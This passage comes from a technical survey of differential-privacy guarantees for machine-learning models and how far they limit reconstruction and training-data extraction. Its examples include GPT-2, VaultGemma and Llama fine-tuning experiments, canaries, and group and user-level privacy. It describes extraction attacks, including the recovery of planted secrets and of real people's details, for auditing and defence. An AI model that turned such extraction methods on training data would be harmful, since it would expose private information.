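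A sharper version multiplies nδ by a factor α, which is at most 1. Writing S for the sum of the coin flips,

α = max over j ≥ 1 of (Pr[S ≥ v − j] − Pr[S ≥ v]) / j.

In this formula, j is the number of records that the algorithm reveals outright. These records matter only if they raise the total from below v to v or more. Revealing many at once must be rarer than revealing a few, because the average number revealed can't exceed nδ. For the bank with δ = 10⁻⁵, this version limits the chance of 100 or more successes to about 10%, whereas under pure DP that chance would be practically zero. The sharper version also replaces p_i with the success rate of the best blind guess about person i, which loosens the bound when some secrets are much more common than others.

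A developer who knows the whole trade-off curve can choose the most useful ε. For example, an algorithm with μ = 0.5 under the replace-one convention satisfies both (2, 9.4 × 10⁻⁶)-DP and (3, 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰)-DP. For a million targets, the simple version gives no useful bound with the first pair. With the second, the coin flips average 20 successes instead of 7.4, but the extra term is nearly zero, and the chance of more than 31 successes is at most about 1%.

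### People with common secrets

Real secrets are rarely as random as the bank's codes. To compare secrets that differ in how guessable they are, *Beyond the Worst Case* uses the advantage (posterior − prior)/(1 − prior), where the prior is the chance of success without the model and the posterior is the chance with it. This is the fraction of the attacker's possible improvement that the model could provide. When δ is negligible, the odds bound limits the advantage to

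p(e^ε − 1) / (1 + p(e^ε − 1)),

where p is the prior probability of the guessed value. Keeping this at or below 0.05 requires

ε ≤ log(1 + 1/(19p)).

The researchers applied this limit to three kinds of secret, each with its own way of estimating the prior.

- **Random nine-digit strings.** Every string has probability 10⁻⁹.
- **Nine-digit numerical passwords.** The researchers assumed that popularity follows Zipf's law, under which a few passwords are very common and most are rare. They note that people have used "123456789" about 43 million times.
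- **Names in emails.** They took 500 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from a bankrupt energy company, and made a list of the names in them. They then put each name into each passage and measured how well GPT-2 predicted the result before any fine-tuning. Rescaling these scores to add up to 1 gave the probability of each name in its context.

The second column of the table below is calculated backwards from the formula and the published budgets.

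| Secret | Probability of the likeliest value | Largest ε that keeps its advantage at or below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit string | 10⁻⁹ | 17.8 |
| Name in an email | about 0.5% | 2.37 |
| Nine-digit password | about 18.5% | 0.25 |

At ε = 1, the advantage for the most common password can reach 0.24, which means the attacker's chance of guessing it correctly rises from about 18.5% to at most 38%. The advantage for the median password stays far below 0.05. At ε = 10, the advantage is negligible for any random string but close to 1 for the most common password and the most likely name.

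An average over random test secrets therefore hides the risk to people whose secrets are easiest to guess. A developer who trains with ε = 10, plants random nine-digit strings in the data and fails to extract any of them has learned almost nothing about the risk to customers with popular passwords. The theorem has a separate β_i for each person, so it can combine small values for most customers with large ones for the few whose secrets are easy to guess.

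The budgets for passwords and names are only as accurate as the estimated priors. If 1% of users had the most common password instead of 18.5%, an ε of 1.83 would be enough. If the text around a name made one candidate 50% likely, ε would have to be about 0.1. An attacker could start from a stronger prior by using a more capable language model, which might predict names much better than GPT-2. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers rarely know the true distribution, and they leave open how the bounds change when the prior is only approximate.

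Another test of the many-target limit used a secret with a high prior. The attack tried to reconstruct each person's sex in 100 realistic, generated census records from noisy counts published with ε = 1. Guessing from the prior alone was right for 56% of people. At that rate, each coin in the theorem has a success probability of about 78%, and the limit at 95% confidence was 84 people out of 100. The attack was right for 65. The gap may mean that the attack was weak or that the limit was loose.

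### Guessable text and absolute risk

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, object that bounds of this kind limit how much the attacker improves on the prior, when the concern is often whether the model produces the text at all. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails and compared the probability of short fragments before and after. Some fragments became much more likely but were still hard to extract. Others were easy to extract even though fine-tuning had little effect on their probability, because the original model could already predict them.

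This distinction matters for copyright, because the owner of a famous book may object to a model that recites it, even if the text is predictable. Liu and colleagues also point out that nobody can estimate priors for natural language accurately. That is a more serious problem for privacy, because underestimating the prior makes the calculated limit too low.

A developer can avoid estimating the whole prior by setting a minimum for how hard the secret is to guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, measure this by min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the likeliest value. Their attacker can send the model any number of prompts but must end with a list of at most m guesses. Under pure DP, the chance that the secret is on the list is at most τ, for any τ up to 50%, if the min-entropy is at least

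ε·log₂e + log₂(m/τ) bits.

With ε = 8, one guess and a tolerated risk of 1%, the secret needs about 18.2 bits. A random six-digit code has 19.9 bits, which is enough, but a four-digit code has only 13.3. If the attacker has 100 guesses, the secret needs 24.8 bits, which takes eight random digits. The most common password in the Zipf model has about 2.4 bits, so no privacy budget could reduce its risk to 1%.

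The same calculation explains why testers plant random secrets, called canaries. Suppose a developer claims pure DP with ε = 2 and an attack recovers half of the canaries. If each canary was one of ten equally likely words, the claim may still be true, because DP allows a success rate of up to 74%. If each was a random four-digit code, DP allows only 0.07%, so the result disproves the claim. Che and colleagues conclude that a successful extraction counts against the claimed budget only if the canary is hard to guess. Random canaries are therefore the right choice for finding errors in DP code, even though they understate the risk to people with common secrets. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Stock, Shilov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates protection for rare secrets at large budgets, but this protection doesn't extend to popular passwords, because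 they are easy to guess.

### The experiment on GPT-2

*Beyond the Worst Case* tested how close a real attack comes to the many-target limit by fine-tuning GPT-2 with DP-SGD on 100 canaries. Each canary consisted of two tokens added to the model's vocabulary. The first identified the canary, and the second was its secret, drawn from ten possibilities. The paper scaled the three priors down to fit these ten values, so a blind guess had a 10% chance of being correct even for a "random string". The attacker knew the prior and the first token, and chose the secret that looked most likely after combining the prior with the final model's predictions.

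New tokens have no meaning to the model before fine-tuning. Earlier research had found that attacks on language models fine-tuned with DP achieved a meaningful success rate only when the canaries used such tokens. The setup therefore favours the attacker in some ways, but its small list of possible secrets makes it a poor measure of the risk for real nine-digit numbers.

The researchers compared this attack and the theoretical limit with an ideal attack on a simpler algorithm. The simpler algorithm represents each possible secret as a vector in a separate direction, adds up the vectors for the 100 true secrets and publishes the sum with Gaussian noise. For each canary, the attacker uses the noisy sum and the prior to calculate the probability of each of the ten possible secrets, then picks the most likely one. No attack on this algorithm can do better. This attack is equivalent to attacking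 DP-SGD with access to every intermediate model if the gradients of all possible canaries point in unrelated directions.

| Comparison | Equally likely secrets | Passwords and names |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit and ideal attack | Almost identical | Limit clearly higher |
| Ideal attack and real attack | Close at ε = 1 and 100, real attack much weaker at ε = 10 | Real attack falls further short |

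The gap between the limit and the ideal attack measures how loose the theorem is for Gaussian noise. There is hardly any gap when secrets are equally likely. The gap is larger for uneven priors because the theorem treats every guess as a guess at the most common secret. An attacker who always names the most common password gains nothing from the model. To benefit, the attacker must sometimes name a rarer password, which is less likely to be right. A bound designed for Gaussian noise might be tighter, but the researchers aren't sure it could be as general.

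The gap between the ideal and real attacks arises because the real attacker has only the final model and may have used it badly. The limit covers everything that training reveals, which may include a secret that the model memorized early and later lost.

The close match at ε = 1 is weaker evidence for the real attack than it seems, because almost any attack would come close to the ideal result there. With noise set for a replace-one budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the ideal attack would recover only about 13 of 100 equally likely secrets, while blind guessing would recover 10. At ε = 10, the ideal attack would recover about 48, so a real attack could fall much further short.

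### Tests on newer and larger models

Other experiments have used newer or larger models and more realistic secrets, but none described here compares an attack with the many-target limit.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with about a billion parameters that Google trained with DP from the start. Its developers gave the model 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly. They found no memorized passages, although every earlier Gemma model trained without DP had some. A passage of 50 tokens is usually much harder to guess than a name or a password, so this result is weak evidence about short, common secrets.

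Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models with one to two billion parameters, repeating each one between 1 and 50 times. After ordinary training, Llama-3.2-1B completed 64% of the secrets repeated ten times and 95% of those repeated twenty times. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, the researchers extracted no secrets in 9,600 attempts across the four models and three training runs of each. They also extracted none when they drew ten random samples per secret, or in further tests at ε = 3 and ε = 8.

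Theory already predicts this outcome for the secrets that appeared once. If a blind guess at an email address succeeds once in a million attempts, the basic bound at ε = 5 limits an attack's success rate to about 0.016%. There were 2,400 such attempts, so even an attack that reached the bound would be expected to succeed less than once. The zeros for repeated secrets are more informative, because the guarantee for one record doesn't cover them. But the attacker could only send prompts, and Noor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack might find more. The noise also badly damaged the models. Llama's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%, and a model that has learned less from its data contains less for an attack to extract.

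Noor and colleagues also checked whether standard privacy scores could identify the secrets at risk. In models trained without noise, they compared the planted secrets that were extracted with those that weren't. A score based on how well the model predicted a secret ranked an extracted secret above an unextracted one 69% of the time. A recent membership test did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Even a reliable test of whose records were in the training data may therefore fail to identify the people whose secrets the model will repeat.

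*Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the largest models in these DP tests, Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on data about fictional authors. The secret was each author's genre. The researchers varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusted the noise to hold ε fixed, and kept only the models that had learned the task well. At ε = 8, some of the 7-billion-parameter models revealed more than 80% of the genres and others revealed almost none. Choosing settings for accuracy tended to increase leakage.

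These results don't contradict the theorem, because genres are easy to guess and the score didn't subtract what an attacker could guess without the model. In the dataset with this large spread, each author's facts also appeared in several paraphrased versions, so the budget for one record understated the author's total influence. But the spread is consistent with Hayes and colleagues' finding that the same ε can mean different risks. The spread also grew with the budget and the size of the dataset, and in separate tests on GPT-2 it grew with the size of the model.

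Attack success also depends on whether the fine-tuning data resembles the model's original training data. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and measured membership inference. At ε = 8, their strongest attack ranked a training example above an unseen one 78% of the time on average when the two datasets were similar, and 73% when they weren't. This modest difference reversed when they trained only the last layer. Membership inference results don't give a reconstruction rate for either kind of data.

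The design of a canary can change the result. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI fine-tuned models of up to 20 billion parameters, without reporting any DP training. When the input contained a code that the model had to repeat in its answer, the model learned to copy the code but often couldn't recall it later, even after many repetitions. When the input hid the code, the model had to memorize it and could often reproduce it. The other canaries in the data also affected memorization. Codes that appeared twice showed signs of memorization when the data also contained codes repeated up to 64 times, but not when every code appeared twice. A developer who plants only one kind of canary may therefore measure a risk very different from the risk to the real records in the same dataset.

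## Checking that one person's data count as one record

Every bound so far applies to one unit of privacy, which is whatever the analysis counts as one record. Suppose a customer typed the same account number in ten emails to a bank. If the unit is an email, the guarantee limits how much any one email can influence the model, but an attacker benefits from the combined influence of all ten. A developer therefore has to find out how many units contain the secret before using a bound.

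### Group privacy

Suppose k records contain the secret. Let D₀ be the real dataset, and replace those records one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k, which doesn't contain the secret at all. Each dataset differs from the next in one record, so the definition of DP applies at every step. For any set S of models,

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ ≤ …

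If one person's data span k records, ε becomes kε and δ becomes δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for that person. The proofs of the reconstruction bounds still work with these larger values.

DP-SGD clips each copy separately, so in full-batch training with Gaussian noise, k copies can move the sum of the gradients k times as far as one copy can, while the noise stays the same. μ therefore becomes kμ, and ρ, which is μ²/2, becomes k²ρ. Bun and Steinke prove that k²ρ is correct for every ρ-zCDP algorithm, and Dong and colleagues prove that kμ is correct for every μ-GDP algorithm.

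Dong and colleagues also give a rule for any trade-off function f. One record can raise an attacker's chance of success from κ to at most 1 − f(κ). To allow for a second record, put that result back into the formula in place of κ, and repeat until all k records are included. With Gaussian noise, each repetition adds μ inside the brackets, which gives

γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + kμ).

The table applies these rules to a random nine-digit number. Both columns use replace-one budgets. An algorithm with μ = 0.5 also satisfies roughly (2, 10⁻⁵)-DP.

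| Records containing the number | Odds bound, pure DP with ε = 2 | Exact bound, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 33% | 16% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A number that appears once is safe, but if it appears ten times, the odds bound allows an attacker to reconstruct it about one time in three. For a secret that is hard to guess, the bound reaches about 50% when the number of copies, k, is log(1/κ)/ε, which is about ten here. At ε = 8, three copies raise the bound to 96%.

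A published (ε, δ) pair is a poor starting point for this calculation because the δ term also grows exponentially with the number of copies. With seven copies, (2, 10⁻⁵)-DP gives no limit, while the exact bound for μ = 0.5 is 0.6%.

*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) handles randomly sampled batches by replacing the single target with a random number of copies. Each of the k records joins a batch with probability q, so the number present follows a binomial distribution. Averaging the ratio at each step over this distribution extends the earlier simulation to groups. In a test with 2,000 steps, q = 0.01 and σ = 1, standard software based on the general rule returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, while Ganesh's calculation gave a finite ε that grew almost in proportion to k.

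Copies also weaken the bounds on average error. For the 100-step run with ρ = 1.05, ten copies of a photograph raise ρ to 105. If the photograph is Gaussian with 3,072 independent directions, the guaranteed relative error falls only from 99.93% to 93%. If it has ten independent directions, it falls from 81% to almost nothing.

The right value of k depends on what needs protecting. If a customer wrote 100 emails and three contain a password, k is 3 for the password, provided the other emails give no clue to it. For a fact that all 100 emails hint at, such as an illness, k is 100.

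### Exact duplicates

In the simplest case, the same text or image appears several times. Noor and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B, without DP, on the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers, varying how often each appeared. The model completed none of them when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times and 90% when each appeared ten times.

Clipping gradients without adding noise did not prevent extraction from Llama-3.2-1B. Almost no secrets could be extracted when they were repeated ten times, but all of them could at fifty. Adding noise at ε = 5 prevented every extraction in the tests, but the theory doesn't guarantee this for repeated secrets. If a secret has a one-in-a-million chance of being guessed blindly, the upper bound on the chance of extracting it is already above 95% with four copies.

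The remedy is deduplication, which means removing the extra copies before training. It requires no additional noise, but the developer has to search the whole dataset, and the model trains on popular passages less often.

Removing exact copies doesn't weaken the guarantee, because adding one record to the original data still changes the deduplicated data by at most one record. It does miss a cropped copy of a photograph, though, or an account number that appears in ten different emails. Programs that look for near-duplicates catch more of these. But if a program keeps one record from each cluster of similar ones, a single new record can merge two clusters and change which records are kept. The developer then has to include that effect in the privacy analysis.

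### One person with many records

Deduplication doesn't help when one person contributes many different records. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, counted the records of each sender in the Enron emails. The median was 2, the average 13.2 and the maximum 5,049. For the sender with 5,049 records, even a record-level ε of 0.01 adds up to about 50.

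User-level DP fixes this by defining neighbouring datasets as ones that differ in all of one user's data. Chua and colleagues tested two ways to achieve it:

- **Cap the records.** Keep at most k records from each user, then add enough noise for the group-privacy calculation to give the intended ε.
- **Clip by user.** Draw a batch of users instead of records, average the gradients of several records from each user, and clip that average once. A user can then move the sum by at most C, however many records they have.

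Clipping by user needs no cap on the number of records per user, but random sampling protects a user less than it protects a record, because there are far fewer users than records. The Enron training set has about 240,000 records from roughly 18,000 senders. A batch of 1,000 records contains 0.4% of the records, while a batch of 1,000 senders contains 5.5% of the senders.

Capping records and adding noise both reduce accuracy. Chua and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model and recording its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Without noise, cutting the cap from ten records per sender to two raised perplexity from 19.5 to 23.0 because the model had less data to learn from. With a cap of ten, noise raised it from 19.5 to 28.5 at ε = 8 and to 35.2 at ε = 1. Noise had a much smaller effect on a collection of book summaries, where the unit was a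 book and perplexity rose from 25.6 to 27.3 at ε = 1.

Newer methods also clip by user. *DP-LAC* (2026) applies user-level DP to federated fine-tuning, where the server limits the whole update from each person's device. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses private emails only to decide how to weight public datasets, and averages a limited number of emails per user before clipping.

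Protecting a larger unit doesn't always make the model much worse. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) designed a method for training on confidential practice problems. The model generates several answers to each problem, and a program rewards the correct ones. The method combines the gradients from all the answers to a problem and clips the result once, because clipping each answer separately would let a problem with G answers move the sum by up to G times the clipping norm. On two public mathematics benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained at ε = 8 kept 85% to 90% of the improvement that training without DP gave. The guarantee covers one problem, so the protection for someone who contributed five still has to be worked out with the group calculation.

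### Records about other people

User-level DP assumes that each record belongs to one person, but an email belongs to at least two, and a reply often quotes the original message. If the unit is everything a person sent, deleting Alice's emails leaves her words in any of Bob's replies that quote them.

*It's My Data Too* (2025) proposes a definition that links each record to everyone it concerns. A person's unit is every record linked to them, whoever wrote it. An email to ten people then counts towards the record cap of the sender and all ten recipients, so a developer may have to discard many group emails to keep everyone under the cap. Clipping by user also doesn't carry over directly, because the users' data overlap.

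Relatives' records are harder to handle because they may be related without mentioning each other. A person's genetic record reveals something about a sibling, and four members of a household may each give the same address. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* allows a developer to treat the household as one unit. If households are independent, treating each one as a unit also satisfies the independence condition for attacks on many targets.

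But larger groups need more noise, and *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) warns that the amount becomes unmanageable as groups grow. Families also don't divide into separate groups, since a cousin in one household has siblings-in-law in another. The paper describes an alternative called Pufferfish privacy, in which the developer lists the facts to protect and states how the data might be correlated. This can require less noise than treating relatives as identical, as in Ghosh and Kleinberg's limit for weak correlations. However, the guarantee then depends on the stated correlations being realistic, while protecting a whole group as one unit allows for any correlation within it.

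### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, shows how much the unit matters. It was then the largest open-weight language model trained with DP from the start, and Noor and colleagues still used it as their example of private pretraining in November 2026. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma*, training satisfies DP with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

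These sequences don't correspond to people or even to documents. Google split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times. Each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

For a random nine-digit number that appears in one sequence, the basic bound is 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. If the number appears once in a document that Google sampled seven times, the bound rises to 0.12%, though a calculation like Ganesh's might lower it. With thirteen or more sequences, the general rule gives no limit for any secret, however random, because the δ term alone exceeds 100%.

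Google's *VaultGemma* announcement describes the same limitation: the model can generally provide a fact that appears in many training sequences, but it responds essentially as if it had not been trained on a fact that appears in only one. The announcement says user-level DP would be a better choice where data clearly map to users.

The developers tested 50-token continuations and found no memorized passages, even when they counted continuations within 10% of the original by edit distance as memorized. They did not look for repeated text when sampling, so the test provides little evidence about passages that occur many times.

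In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran the same kind of test on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text.

| Model | Passages completed exactly |
|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.9% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. DP may explain why it memorized less than the others, but Gemma 2 is twice as large and Llama had different training data, which could also account for the difference.

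These results don't contradict the guarantee, as Diwan and colleagues acknowledge. In one case, VaultGemma produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that nobody could guess. If the hash had been in only five training sequences, the group bound would put the chance of this at about 4 in 10 million, so it was probably in many more. Diwan and colleagues also obtained real people's details from 2 of 200 simple prompts, but couldn't confirm that the details came from the training data.

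### Data outside the private training step

A DP guarantee covers only the data that the DP algorithm processed. Many developers use DP to fine-tune a model that somebody else pretrained without it, which leaves the pretraining data unprotected. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because private fine-tuning doesn't erase what the model has already memorized. If a customer's account number was also on a public web page, the privacy budget for fine-tuning doesn't bound the chance of extracting it.

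*Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) points out that VaultGemma's guarantee doesn't extend to secrets added in later fine-tuning. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the model without DP, it revealed 46% of the secrets they had repeated fifty times in the fine-tuning data.

Preparation for training can leak information too. Google built VaultGemma's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, without DP. Its developers also chose the training settings by fitting formulas to many smaller runs, and the technical report doesn't specify whether the stated ε covers those runs. If trial runs use the private data, the choice of settings depends on those data. Twenty trials with μ = 0.5 have a combined μ of about 2.2, which raises the limit for a nine-digit number that appears once from 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ to about 8 × 10⁻⁵. The higher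 limit covers publishing all twenty models, so the risk from publishing only the best one may be lower. Tuning on public data avoids the problem. Zhao and colleagues state their ε of 8 per run, so it doesn't cover a series of experiments.

Finally, a system may give the model private text after training. A bank's chatbot might search customer files and put the relevant passages in the prompt, where the model can copy them. DP training can't prevent this, because the text never went through the training algorithm. The bank needs access controls or a separate DP mechanism for the search, though the DP mechanism can make the system less accurate. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to the similarity scores used in such searches. In one of its tests, accuracy fell from 55% to 39% at ε = 1 and returned to 55% only at ε = 100 with δ = 0.01, a budget that offers very little formal protection.

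## What changes when the attacker is assumed to know less

Suppose a developer takes one full-batch step of DP-SGD with σ = 1 on records of 1,000 values each. An attacker with a shortlist of ten candidates can pick the right one up to 39% of the time. An attacker who knows only the size of the records, and uses the noisy gradient as the reconstruction, gets a result whose correlation with the true record averages at most 3%. A developer who can rule out the shortlist can therefore report a much lower risk or add less noise, but the lower figure doesn't hold if an attacker does have a shortlist.

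Researchers have weakened the informed adversary in several ways, each with its own point of failure.

| What the attacker lacks | What the developer gains | What makes the figure void |
|---|---|---|
| Any idea what the data look like | A large expected error | Knowledge of typical records |
| Candidates far from a known point | Less noise for the same ε | Candidates outside the chosen radius |
| The intermediate steps of training | A smaller budget for some models | A leaked checkpoint |
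| The model itself | Low measured success | Access to the model |

### No idea what the data look like

*Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (Ziller, Riess and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who controls the model but has never seen the data, such as a dishonest server in federated learning. The server sends out a "model" that has one weight for each of a record's N values and uses their weighted sum as the loss. The gradient for each weight is then the corresponding value, so without DP a single update reveals the record.

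With DP-SGD, the attacker receives

X̂ = βX + noise,

where X is the record, β is the factor by which clipping shrinks it, and the noise in each value has standard deviation σC. Ziller and colleagues take X̂ as the reconstruction and limit its expected quality by three measures:

- The mean squared error is at least C²σ².
- The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality in decibels, is at most 10·log₁₀(w²/(C²σ²)), where w is the range of the pixel values.
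- The normalised cross-correlation, which compares the pattern of light and dark in two images, is at most 1/√(1 + Nσ²).

An attacker who receives T updates from the same record can average them, which replaces σ² with σ²/T in all three formulas.

The first two limits depend on the clipping norm C, although C has no effect on the privacy budget. With σ = 1, the minimum squared error is 0.0001 for C = 0.01 and 100 for C = 10. The attacker with ten candidates succeeds at most 39% of the time in both cases. For pixel values between 0 and 1, guessing mid-grey for every pixel gives an error far below 100, so the error formula describes one way of using the gradient and doesn't limit every attacker who lacks a prior.

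The correlation is more informative because it ignores overall brightness. Substituting ρ = T/(2σ²) gives √(2ρ/(2ρ + N)) as the limit on the correlation. For the earlier 100-step run, with ρ = 1.05 and images of N = 3,072 values, the limit is 2.6%. It reaches 71% when ρ is N/2, which is close to the threshold that Cairney-Leeming and colleagues found for high-dimensional records.

Ziller and colleagues also express their results as reconstruction robustness. If clipping leaves the record unchanged, the squared error is C²σ²/N times a chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom. With N = 1,000 and C = σ = 1, the squared error falls below 0.9 about 1% of the time and practically never below 0.5.

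The formulas were tested in attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs. The limits on squared error and signal-to-noise ratio were tight when the clipping threshold C was large enough to leave every gradient unclipped. The correlation limit was tightest when C was small enough to clip every gradient.

The limit is looser for an attacker who knows something about photographs. If the attacker learns from public images that the target varies in only ten directions, N falls from 3,072 to 10, and at ρ = 100 the limit on the correlation rises from 25% to 98%. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic because an attacker could also clean up the noisy image with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise.

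### A target near a known point

In *Ball Differential Privacy*, the developer chooses a distance r within which records must be protected from being told apart. A public program first converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar records close together. Two datasets are neighbours only if they differ in one record, and the two versions of that record have the same label and embeddings at most r apart. The usual (ε, δ) inequality has to hold only for these neighbours.

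This saves noise when the developer trains a simple classifier and adds Gaussian noise to the finished weights. With n records and a regularisation strength of λ, moving one record by r moves the best weights by at most

Δ_r = L·r/(λn),

where L measures how quickly a record's gradient changes as the record moves. The noise needed for a given ε and δ is proportional to Δ_r, and so to r. If the most distant records with the same label are 10r apart, this method needs a tenth of the noise that would protect all of them.

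For an attacker who already knows that the target lies within r of some known point, the limit on success is

γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + Δ_r/s),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise. With ten equally likely candidates and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 20% at ε = 2 and 60% at ε = 8. Choosing a smaller radius doesn't change these figures, because the noise shrinks along with Δ_r. It does reduce the number of records that the guarantee makes hard to tell apart.

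The accuracy gains vary widely. The researchers compared classifiers on seven datasets at ε = 2, setting the radius r to the median distance between records with the same label. Accuracy on a collection of bank customers' questions rose from 27% with ordinary DP to 64%, but on a collection of news articles it rose only from 85.6% to 86.2%. With a larger radius that covered 95% of the distances, accuracy on the bank questions was 52%.

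The lower noise also made attacks somewhat more successful in some tests. The researchers gave an informed attacker ten candidates inside the ball. The attacker computed the model each candidate would have produced and picked the candidate whose model was closest to the released one. This is the best possible attack when the candidates are equally likely. At ε = 8, it succeeded between 10% and 41% of the time, depending on the dataset and radius, always below the 60% limit. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 37% of the time at one radius, compared with 28% under ordinary DP.

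Protection weakens quickly outside the ball because Δ_r/s grows in proportion to the distance. The table shows the results of the same formula with the noise for ε = 2.

| Distance of the ten candidates from the known point | Limit on success |
|---|---|
| up to r | 20% |
| up to 2r | 35% |
| up to 5r | 83% |
| up to 10r | 99.9% |

An attacker who knows less than the theorem assumes can also do better than a careless calculation suggests. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely candidates in 1,000 widely separated groups of ten, and each group fits inside one ball. Ordinary DP at ε = 2 limits the chance of naming the right record to about 0.05%. The ball guarantee allows the model to reveal the group, which leaves the attacker with ten candidates and raises the limit to 20%. The developer therefore has to calculate κ within a ball rather than over all the candidates.

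This method doesn't protect labels, so it would be a poor choice if the label were a diagnosis. The radius must also be public or come from a private calculation, since choosing it from sensitive records could leak information. The proof covers convex models released once and doesn't yet extend to DP-SGD.

### Only the final model

A developer who never releases the intermediate steps of training may get a better guarantee, depending on the loss and on how often training uses the target example.

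The simplest case is a linear loss, whose gradients don't depend on the weights. With a constant learning rate, an attacker who sees only the final weights can learn only the sum of the noisy gradients. If the target takes part only in the first of T steps, its contribution is mixed with the noise from all T steps, which reduces μ from 1/σ to 1/(σ√T). With σ = 1 and 100 steps, the limit for a four-digit licence plate falls from 0.3% to 0.015%. But if the target takes part in every step, its contributions add up too, and μ is T/(σ√T) = √T/σ. This is the ordinary full-batch value, so hiding the steps doesn't lower the limit.

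Randomly sampled batches fall in between. *It's Our Loss* describes an earlier result for linear losses, in which the target's total contribution is the number of steps that included it, which is random. With σ = 1, q = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, that result gives a limit of 39% for ten candidates, compared with about 51% if the attacker sees every step.

Researchers have proved more for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped. If the loss is also smooth and the steps are small enough, two slightly different training runs never drift further apart, while fresh noise hides the difference. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) reviews these results. For smooth convex losses with bounded gradients and weights confined to a bounded region, the privacy loss eventually stops growing, however long training continues. For strongly convex losses, which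 curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, it approaches its limit exponentially fast.

Watkins and Arora add a theorem for a different kind of training, in which the developer draws the noise once at the start and then runs ordinary gradient descent. For regularised models such as logistic regression, the privacy guarantee for the final weights approaches the guarantee for the exact optimum as the number of steps grows. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) gives a formula for the Rényi privacy loss of the last step in linear regression with shuffled data.

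These proofs mostly do not cover neural networks. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (2024) does not assume convexity or smoothness but, as Watkins and Arora note, still requires a bounded region. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* calls a similar requirement in an earlier proof unrealistic for large networks.

*It's Our Loss* gives a counterexample showing that no proof can cover every loss. At each step, the gradient of its loss calculates how strongly the latest noisy update suggests that the target took part, and adds the result to a running total stored in the weights. The best membership test needs only this total, so the final weights are enough to run it. Nobody would train a useful model with this loss, but a guarantee for arbitrary losses has to cover it.

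Audits of ordinary networks give mixed evidence on whether hiding the intermediate training steps reduces leakage. Modi and colleagues report that tests using only the final model have measured leakage close to the proven budget, in line with earlier tests that came within about 30% of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* cautions that final-model tests typically train on artificial datasets, which can ruin the model's accuracy or may not reflect a real threat. *Tighter Privacy Auditing* found signs that hiding the steps helps when batches are small. Even so, the measured leakage from a target used only in the first step levelled off above zero, whereas it would keep falling for convex losses.

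### Only synthetic data

An organisation can also keep its model secret and publish only a table of artificial records. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, tested fourteen attacks on thirteen methods of producing such tables, two of which edit real records. The attacker sees the published table and a few facts about each target, such as age and sex, and tries to guess the other fields. Correct guesses score more when the value is rare. Always guessing the most common value of a field with C possible values scores 100/C percent.

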